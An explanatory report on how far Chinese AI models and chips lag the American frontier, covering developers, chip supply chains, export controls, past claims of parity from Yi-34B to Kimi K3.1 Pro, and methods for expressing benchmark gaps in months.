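# How close Chinese AI models and chips are to the American frontier

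## The labs, the chips and the terms used to compare them

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and most estimates put the Chinese models some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found an average lag of seven months in data from 2023 to the end of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a more recent, shorter lag. On 3 December 2026, a leading Chinese model had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

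The gap is far wider in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. An earlier estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was about 4%, even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American developers, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

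The gaps of a few months and a factor of 25 seem hard to reconcile partly because they measure different things. The 4% compares two manufacturers, but Chinese developers do not rely only on Huawei. They have also bought, rented and sometimes smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of all AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That gap of about seven to one is still large, but smaller than the factor of 25 between the manufacturers.

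### The developers

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3 caused alarm in Silicon Valley in July 2026 (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). In October Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as the same model with further training.

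DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous abroad in January 2025 with its R1 model. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. GLM-5.2 was the best model available for free download in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released its M4 model in December 2026.

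Two of the Chinese developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, are large companies whose other businesses can fund their AI research. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and video generators such as Seedance. 01.AI was important mainly in the early years. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded it in 2023, and its Yi models were among the first from China to draw wide attention abroad.

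On the American side, Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) also train large models.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs all of these models through the same nine *benchmarks*, or sets of tasks, and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's model ranks first with 65 points, making it the strongest public American model in December 2026 by this measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 tie for the highest Chinese score with 47 points, according to the Chinese news report *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (IT之家, 2026).

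An average hides a lot of variation between tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on general command-line tasks, but it scored 34% on command-line scientific research tasks, against 63% for the leader. The comparison is also limited to public models, and developers on both sides may have stronger ones that they have not released.

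Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means that anyone can download the finished model and run it. Some published lag estimates are for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Such estimates are only a rough guide to the lag for Chinese models, because Amazon has also released an open-weight model and Artificial Analysis lists the Chinese model MiniMax-M4 as proprietary.

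### Models, parameters and operations

All of these companies build *large language models*, which are neural networks trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. A model generates an essay or a computer program one token at a time, adding each new token to the text from which it predicts the next.

The *parameters* (or weights) are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Most of the largest models now use a design called a mixture of experts, which splits the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few, so developers often quote two sizes. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters in total, of which 66 billion, or about 2.4%, are active for any given token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines how much arithmetic each token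 takes.

The usual unit for that arithmetic is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the token through the network and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's database.

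Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A training run might achieve 40% of that, and at that rate 2,000 H100s would need about seven weeks to train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is about 20 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is nearly 150 times that figure. Epoch labels both estimates speculative because most American developers do not publish how much compute they use.

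### What the computing power is for

*Training* produces a model and *inference* runs it. A developer needs computing power for both, and for extensive experiments before the final training run.

Researchers first test ideas about the network's design or the mix of data on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. A published figure for a final training run excludes these experiments, so they are easy to overlook. A developer with few chips can still carry out one large run, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand, and it loses more if the run goes wrong.

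The final run starts with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training computing power for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together take 30–40% of the computing power MiniMax uses for research and development. Much of that is inference, since the model has to produce the attempts, so a chip that is only good at running models can still help to train them.

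Serving millions of users also takes a lot of chips, and modern models give better answers when they use more computing power on each one. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A developer that is short of chips may have to offer customers less computing power per answer, or charge more for it, even if its model is just as good.

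### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round wafer and cuts them apart, and each piece is a *die*. The *logic die* does the arithmetic. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, sits beside it. Both rest on an *interposer*, a layer of silicon with very fine wiring that carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, join two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

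A logic die's potential speed depends a good deal on its *process node*, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it, because a newer node fits more transistors into the same area. According to Epoch AI, the process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process Huawei's manufacturer has in mass production fits 113 million.

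A chip designer can make up for some of this with bigger dies, but bigger dies fail more often. If defects land at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square millimetre, then the *yield*, or share of working dies, is roughly

yield ≈ e^(−D × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a phone chip work. With the same density of defects, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This is probably why Huawei made the logic dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, much smaller than those in its predecessor.

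Memory matters most when a model is answering. Inference begins with *prefill*, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, and the speed of this stage depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called *decode*. The chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again for every token, so the speed of decode depends on how fast the chip can move data.

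MiniMax M4, for example, fills 2,740 gigabytes if each parameter takes up one byte. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with the faster memory, holds 144 gigabytes, so it takes 20 of them just to store the model. Generating each token requires reading 66 gigabytes of active parameters. One 950DT could read that much about 60 times a second, and Nvidia's B300 about 120 times. These are not actual speeds, because real systems share the work among many chips and serve many users with each read, but they show why a shortage of HBM is so damaging.

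No company makes all of these parts. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the logic dies. Nvidia gets its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei is trying to build a similar supply chain inside China, with SMIC as its manufacturer and CXMT as its main domestic source of memory.

| Part of the chain | Nvidia | Huawei (Ascend chips) |
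|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, with smaller amounts from XMC |
| Software for programming the chip | CUDA | CANN |

The right-hand column is partly aspirational. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Besides Huawei, Chinese sellers of AI chips include Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist firm Cambricon. Huawei shipped about half of the 1.65 million Chinese-made AI cards sold in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million there that year. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now puts the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

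Chip counts can be misleading because one chip may do many times the work of another, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950DT is about half an H100-equivalent. The unit is convenient, but it relies on manufacturers' ratings and ignores memory and software. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the performance of chips from Huawei, whose CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

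*Export controls* are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking machines to China, or ban the sale. They stop buyers in China from legally getting Nvidia's best chips and foreign HBM, and stop SMIC from buying the machines it would need to match TSMC's transistors.

### The questions to answer

A claim such as "China is seven months behind" rests on a choice of models, a choice of tests and usually some unstated view about chips. Judging it means working through these questions:

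1. How well have earlier claims that China had caught up held out?
2. Which models is the claim comparing, and how does a difference in scores become a number of months?
3. Does the gap stay the same on tests that the developers could not prepare for?
4. How do Chinese developers get so close with less computing power? Possible explanations include more efficient methods and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
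5. How many AI chips can China make, and which part runs short first?
6. How much do imported, smuggled and rented chips add?
7. Can Chinese chips train a leading model, or are they mainly useful for running one?
8. Is the gap likely to close or to widen?
9. What does its size mean for the balance between the two countries, and for their chances of cooperating?

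## Earlier claims that China had caught up, and what followed

Since late 2023, people have repeatedly responded to strong Chinese releases by claiming that China has caught up with the United States or soon will. None of these claims has held for long. But people who dismissed the same models were often just as wrong, and both mistakes tend to recur with each new release.

### Yi-34B, November 2023

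Yi-34B is a useful case because the episode is over and its outcome is known, though it has no bearing on how good Chinese models are today.

01.AI released the 34-billion-parameter model in early November 2023. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, soon ranked it first on its leaderboard of pre-trained base models, which predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. The model outscored Meta's Llama 2, the standard open-weight model of the time. The South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*, a Bloomberg story, described a model that beat "Silicon Valley's best, on at least certain metrics". Vice's *China-U.S. AI Arms Race Heats Up* called it an early win for China.

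The leaderboard covered only models that anyone could download, so OpenAI's were not on it. For those, readers had to wait for 01.AI (2024), in *Yi*, the company's technical report:

| Test | Yi-34B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.3 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 81.4 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 54.3 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Code | 32.1 | 54.8 | 65.3 |
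| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.6 | 66.1 |

Yi-34B beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams and trailed it badly on reasoning, code and mathematics, where 01.AI's own researchers called the gap "huge". Overall it was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which was then about a year old. (In July 2026 DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* put China's former lag at up to five years. If it was ever that long, it was before Yi.)

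The model's small size should have been a warning. 01.AI had chosen 34 billion parameters so that a compressed version would fit on a high-end gaming card. It trained the model on 3.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb. DeepSeek used five times as many to train V3 a year later.

The chat version's ranking also depended heavily on the test. *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI's page for the model, advertised second place behind GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares a model's answers with reference answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Yi was rated 1110, compared with 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. With a 133-point lead, GPT-4 Turbo should have won about 68% of its comparisons with Yi (1 / (1 + 10^(−133/400))).

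A developer who posts as ehartford pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two components. 01.AI apologised for an "oversight" and promised to change the names back. In February 2024 the *New York Times* mistakenly presented the episode as evidence that Chinese AI depends on American technology.

This confused a design with a trained model. An architecture is a plan for a network, and 01.AI had used Meta's plan but trained its own parameters from scratch on its own data. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, explained in a reply to the newspaper that Meta had not invented the plan's main features. One of them, the method for tracking each token's position in the text, came from researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company. The developer who had raised the issue told the South China Morning Post that this kind of borrowing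 was normal (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*).

01.AI stopped pursuing the frontier because of the cost. In November 2023, Lee said that the company's next proprietary model should be able to compete with GPT-4, and that 01.AI had overdrawn its bank account to buy chips, according to The Decoder. In a January 2025 interview, KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he said that only tech giants could afford to train the largest models. He said that members of his pre-training team had received offers from Alibaba, that 01.AI would not train anything larger than its existing model, Yi-Lightning, and that the company owned no GPUs.

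Anyone who judged China by 01.AI alone would have concluded that the country was dropping out of the race in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. In March 2025, Lee made a somewhat better forecast, predicting that the Chinese industry would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (TechNode, 2025), but he left out Moonshot and Zhipu, which went on to make some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

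### DeepSeek-V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025

DeepSeek had a much better claim to have caught up than 01.AI. Its V3 model, from December 2024, was about as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the two on four tests that were popular at the time, using a scale that sets the best result to 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and V3 94.1.

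By then OpenAI already had a different kind of product, o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. It was a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 79.8% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, about level with o1. In programming contests R1 did better than 96% of human competitors. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a description of its training method, neither of which OpenAI had released for o1.

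On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost more than $589 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss for any company up to that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected. That fear was a guess about future sales and is poor evidence of how R1 compared with American models. Cloutier and colleagues note that AI infrastructure stocks soon recovered.

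Guo and colleagues claimed less for R1 than the reaction to their paper suggested. They wrote that it could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. On the broader set of reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was 12.1 points behind at its release. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had advanced the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was weak at writing and running code, the work that customers would soon pay most for.

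Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the time that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, as Maginative reported in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he ran a competitor and wanted tighter export controls. But his estimate still holds up well. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and the R1 update also fits his range.

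R1 had matched o1 on the tasks o1 was known for, and many people concluded that it matched o1 overall. But someone who had followed Chinese AI only through Yi would not have expected R1 to match o1 even on those tasks.

### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

The next big claim came in November 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. It matched or beat GPT-5 on several published tests and scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, which tests how persistently a model searches the web. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that the gap between closed and freely available models had effectively collapsed for advanced reasoning and coding, according to The Digital Insider's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot outperforms GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025).

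GPT-5 was three months old by then. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first really reliable *agent*, a model that can carry out a long task on a computer by itself. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 surpassed it 4.8 months later on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues use for agents.

Cloutier and colleagues think this is a cycle. An American company discovers something that works, builds a model around it and jumps ahead. Other developers then figure out what it did, copy it and close the gap. If that is right, claims of parity should be most common late in a cycle, when the follower has mastered the old skill and the leader is about to release a model with a new one. VentureBeat's timing fits this very well. The same analysis also found, less comfortably for American companies, that open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up in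 each cycle as in the one before.

Two reputable assessments from the spring of 2026 appear to conflict. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The US government's AI testing centre judged that DeepSeek V4, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

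Both could be true even if they had assessed the same models with the same tests, because the time that a percentage gap between scores represents depends on how fast the best score is rising. If the best score rose 4% a year, for example, a gap of 2.7% would amount to eight months.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 followed in June. Some observers called it another "DeepSeek moment", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Cloutier and colleagues found that it had overtaken GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship of six months earlier. Also in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model up to then.

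### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot, a start-up with about 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and the largest open-weight model so far.

This time, the release of Kimi K3 mainly embarrassed the sceptics. Only days earlier, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* noted when K3 came out. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027.

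Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted how often it beat each of three American models:

| American model | Released before K3 by | K3 did better on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |

K3 also did well in outside tests. It came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and became the first Chinese model to lead the front-end coding ranking of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users compare web pages the models built.

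Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called the result "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation of American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His argument depends on the gap being small, just as Amodei's was easier to make if DeepSeek was well behind.

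Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, made the claim most directly. Two days after the release, he published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", as Shen quotes him. A figure like that could come from the ages of the models ranked near K3. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, and the only models ranked above K3 were five weeks and one week old.

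But this relies on a particular set of tests. On Moonshot's list, scaling01 counted 12 benchmarks for understanding images, 12 for agents, 8 for coding and 3 for knowledge and reasoning. The list had no tests of very long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and no mathematics that scaling01 considered serious. None of the tests measured how many tokens a model uses to reach its answer, and scaling01 thinks K3 uses more than its American rivals. A developer can choose tests on which its model looks good, and even on this list K3 lost to Fable 5 about two times out of three.

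K3's results were more mixed on tests that Moonshot had not chosen. In Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* notes that K3 also ranked considerably lower on Arena's overall text list than on its coding list, but still concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI were only slightly ahead. scaling01 combined K3's results across a wider range of tests and estimated a lag of about five months. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

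Comparing release dates also leaves out models that American companies have not yet released to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April, 100 days before K3 came out, and its own employees had been using a version since February. The company restricted access because the model was so good at hacking. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5. If so, counting from Fable 5's public release makes the gap look too short. But Moonshot presumably also finished K3 some time before announcing it, and nobody outside the company knows how long before.

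K3's price advantage also depended on which American model it was compared with. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) suggested that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.95 per task on average, about a third of the $2.75 for Fable 5 but only 10% less than the $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

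K3 was still a strong model. scaling01, who wrote the most thorough rebuttal of the claim that China had caught up, accepts that K3's coding was comparable to that of the American frontier models. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that can speed up AI research. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and did not think distillation could explain its performance.

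Cloutier and colleagues, whose firm had just dismissed Chinese labs, found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of agent tests. But they kept using Fable for their daily work, partly, they thought, because Anthropic had built better products around its model. They also pointed out that any developer can prepare for a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble it.

Fedasiuk was right that six to eight months had become too long an estimate for some work, especially coding. "Weeks" fairly described K3's position on front-end coding and perhaps on agent tasks. It was wrong for mathematics, and his title made a claim about frontier AI as a whole.

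### The autumn of 2026

Both sides had made predictions that readers could check over the next few months. Axios warned that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly. scaling01 expected the next American models to be so much better that people would stop talking about China catching up.

The American companies did release stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 104 billion active parameters. It entered Artificial Analysis' index in fourth place with 55 points, 11 more than K3, according to China Daily. After three months of further training, Moonshot had a much better model, but it ranked one place lower than K3 had at its release.

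Moonshot again had a model that was level with the best on one test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well agents carry out practical computing tasks, the company reported scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Opus 5.5.

Moonshot had also removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training to avoid publishing a model that would extend what attackers can do. On its internal hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a comparable version without this precaution scored 90.5%. Moonshot, like American companies, therefore has abilities that its public models lack, though this example concerns only one skill.

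*China Daily* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the performance gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3%, the smallest it had recorded. But in the same article, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems, and that it needed more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches.

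Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than three weeks after K3.1 Pro came out, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Alibaba did not release the weights, so outsiders can test the model only through its own service. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model was in commercial use by early December, running partly on Huawei chips.

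K3.1 Pro's score on Artificial Analysis' index has since fallen from 55 to 47, presumably because the index now uses different tests. Still, Fable 5.2's lead of 18 points is much larger than the 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence found weeks earlier, before Fable 5.2 came out.

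## Defining the gap and calculating it in months

Kimi K3 was five weeks, five months or eleven months behind the American frontier when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, depending on what "behind" means. All three figures come from scaling01.

### Behind in what sense?

People who talk about the gap usually mean the *backward-looking gap*, which is how long ago the best American model first reached the ability of today's best Chinese model. Anyone can calculate it from past release dates and scores. The *forward-looking gap* is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. This is a forecast, so it is much less certain.

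The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level, and the forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady rate. Suppose American models gain 14 points a year on some scale, Chinese models gain 10, and the American lead is 7 points. American models took six months to gain their last 7 points, so the backward-looking gap is six months. Chinese models will need more than eight months to gain the same 7 points.

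The gap also depends on the skill being measured. The Decoder reported that K3 had a rating of 1,679 for front-end coding on Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631, so K3 had no lag in that skill. On FrontierMath, K3 was more than seven months behind. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier, while some American models solved close to 90%.

American models are uneven too, so which one marks the frontier depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but scored 164 on the software scale, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

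The lag is different for open-weight models. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129 on Epoch AI's general index, and the best Chinese model scored 125. By December 2026 the order had reversed. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

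### Putting old and new models on one scale

Measuring a lag requires scores that are comparable over several years, but few benchmarks last that long because most tests are either too hard for older models or too easy for newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

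The idea comes from *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, each question has one parameter, its difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

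The two-parameter form gives each question a slope as well:

probability of a correct answer = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the slope is 2, and a 62% chance if it is 0.5. A question with a steep slope distinguishes well between test-takers whose ability is near its difficulty, but gives little information about anyone else.

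The ECI applies this to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one. B's results link the two tests, so one can compare A with C although they have no test in common. In practice there are many such links, and Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

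The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Before that, and for models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but "the months are denser now". A four-month lag in 2026 equals nearly 5 points, which would have taken more than nine months to gain at the old rate. The lag in months can therefore shrink without Chinese models getting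 any closer in ability.

### From scores to months

Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. One solution is to calculate a range from the nearest American models on either side of that score. Counting from the first American model that scored higher gives the shortest lag, and counting from the last American record-holder that scored lower gives the longest.

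*Interpolation* gives a single figure by assuming that the frontier rose steadily between those two models:

matching date = date of lower model + (Chinese score − lower score) / (higher score − lower score) × days between the two models

In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, K3 scores 157.33. The model just below it is GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, with 156.22, and the model just above it is GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, with 158.55. K3's score is 48% of the way between theirs, and 48% of the 28 days between their dates is about 13 days, so the matching date is 18 February. K3 came out 148 days later, on 16 July, which makes the lag 4.9 months. Measured from GPT-5.4 Pro's date the lag would be 4.4 months, and from GPT-5.3 Codex's it would be 5.3.

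The limits are close together only because OpenAI released the two models a month apart. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini on the same index. Those two models scored nearly seven points apart and came out twelve weeks apart, so V3's lag was anywhere from 3.5 to 6.2 months. Interpolation would give a figure in the middle, but it assumes a steady rise, and the public frontier stayed flat that summer before jumping.

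The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exact, interpolating from each end gives lags of 7.3 and 3.8 months, so quoting K3's lag to a decimal place is too precise.

The other approach is to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance in time between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it uses more of the data, treats the two countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But a fitted line smooths over sudden changes. scaling01 admits that if K3 was the start of faster progress in China, a line that runs mostly through older models would not show it.

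The choice of Chinese model can affect the estimated gap more than the choice of method. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least 8.5 months behind at its release in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. The US government's eight-month estimate, from about the same time, was for DeepSeek V4.

### Kimi K3 by every method

The results below are scaling01's, except for the lag of 4.9 months, which comes from Epoch's later scores.

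| Scale | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Interpolation | 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, preliminary score | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, preliminary score | Interpolation | 5.3 |
| ECI, later score | Interpolation | 4.9 |
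| ECI, preliminary score | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward-looking | Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| ECI, forward-looking | Trend for all Chinese models | 11 |

Most of the spread in the backward-looking figures comes from the choice of tests. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Tests of agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of that index, by scaling01's count, and K3 did very well on both. The preliminary ECI score also included FrontierMath, chess puzzles and a test of factual knowledge. scaling01 considers Artificial Analysis' index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That seems fair, which means the index's gap of six weeks may be the more relevant figure for a company choosing a coding assistant.

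Artificial Analysis' index has not always shown a shorter lag for Chinese models than the ECI. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind on the index, much more than on the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis' index and at least 8.5 on the ECI. Between December 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek caught up quickly on the tasks that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily, but fell further behind on Epoch's broader set.

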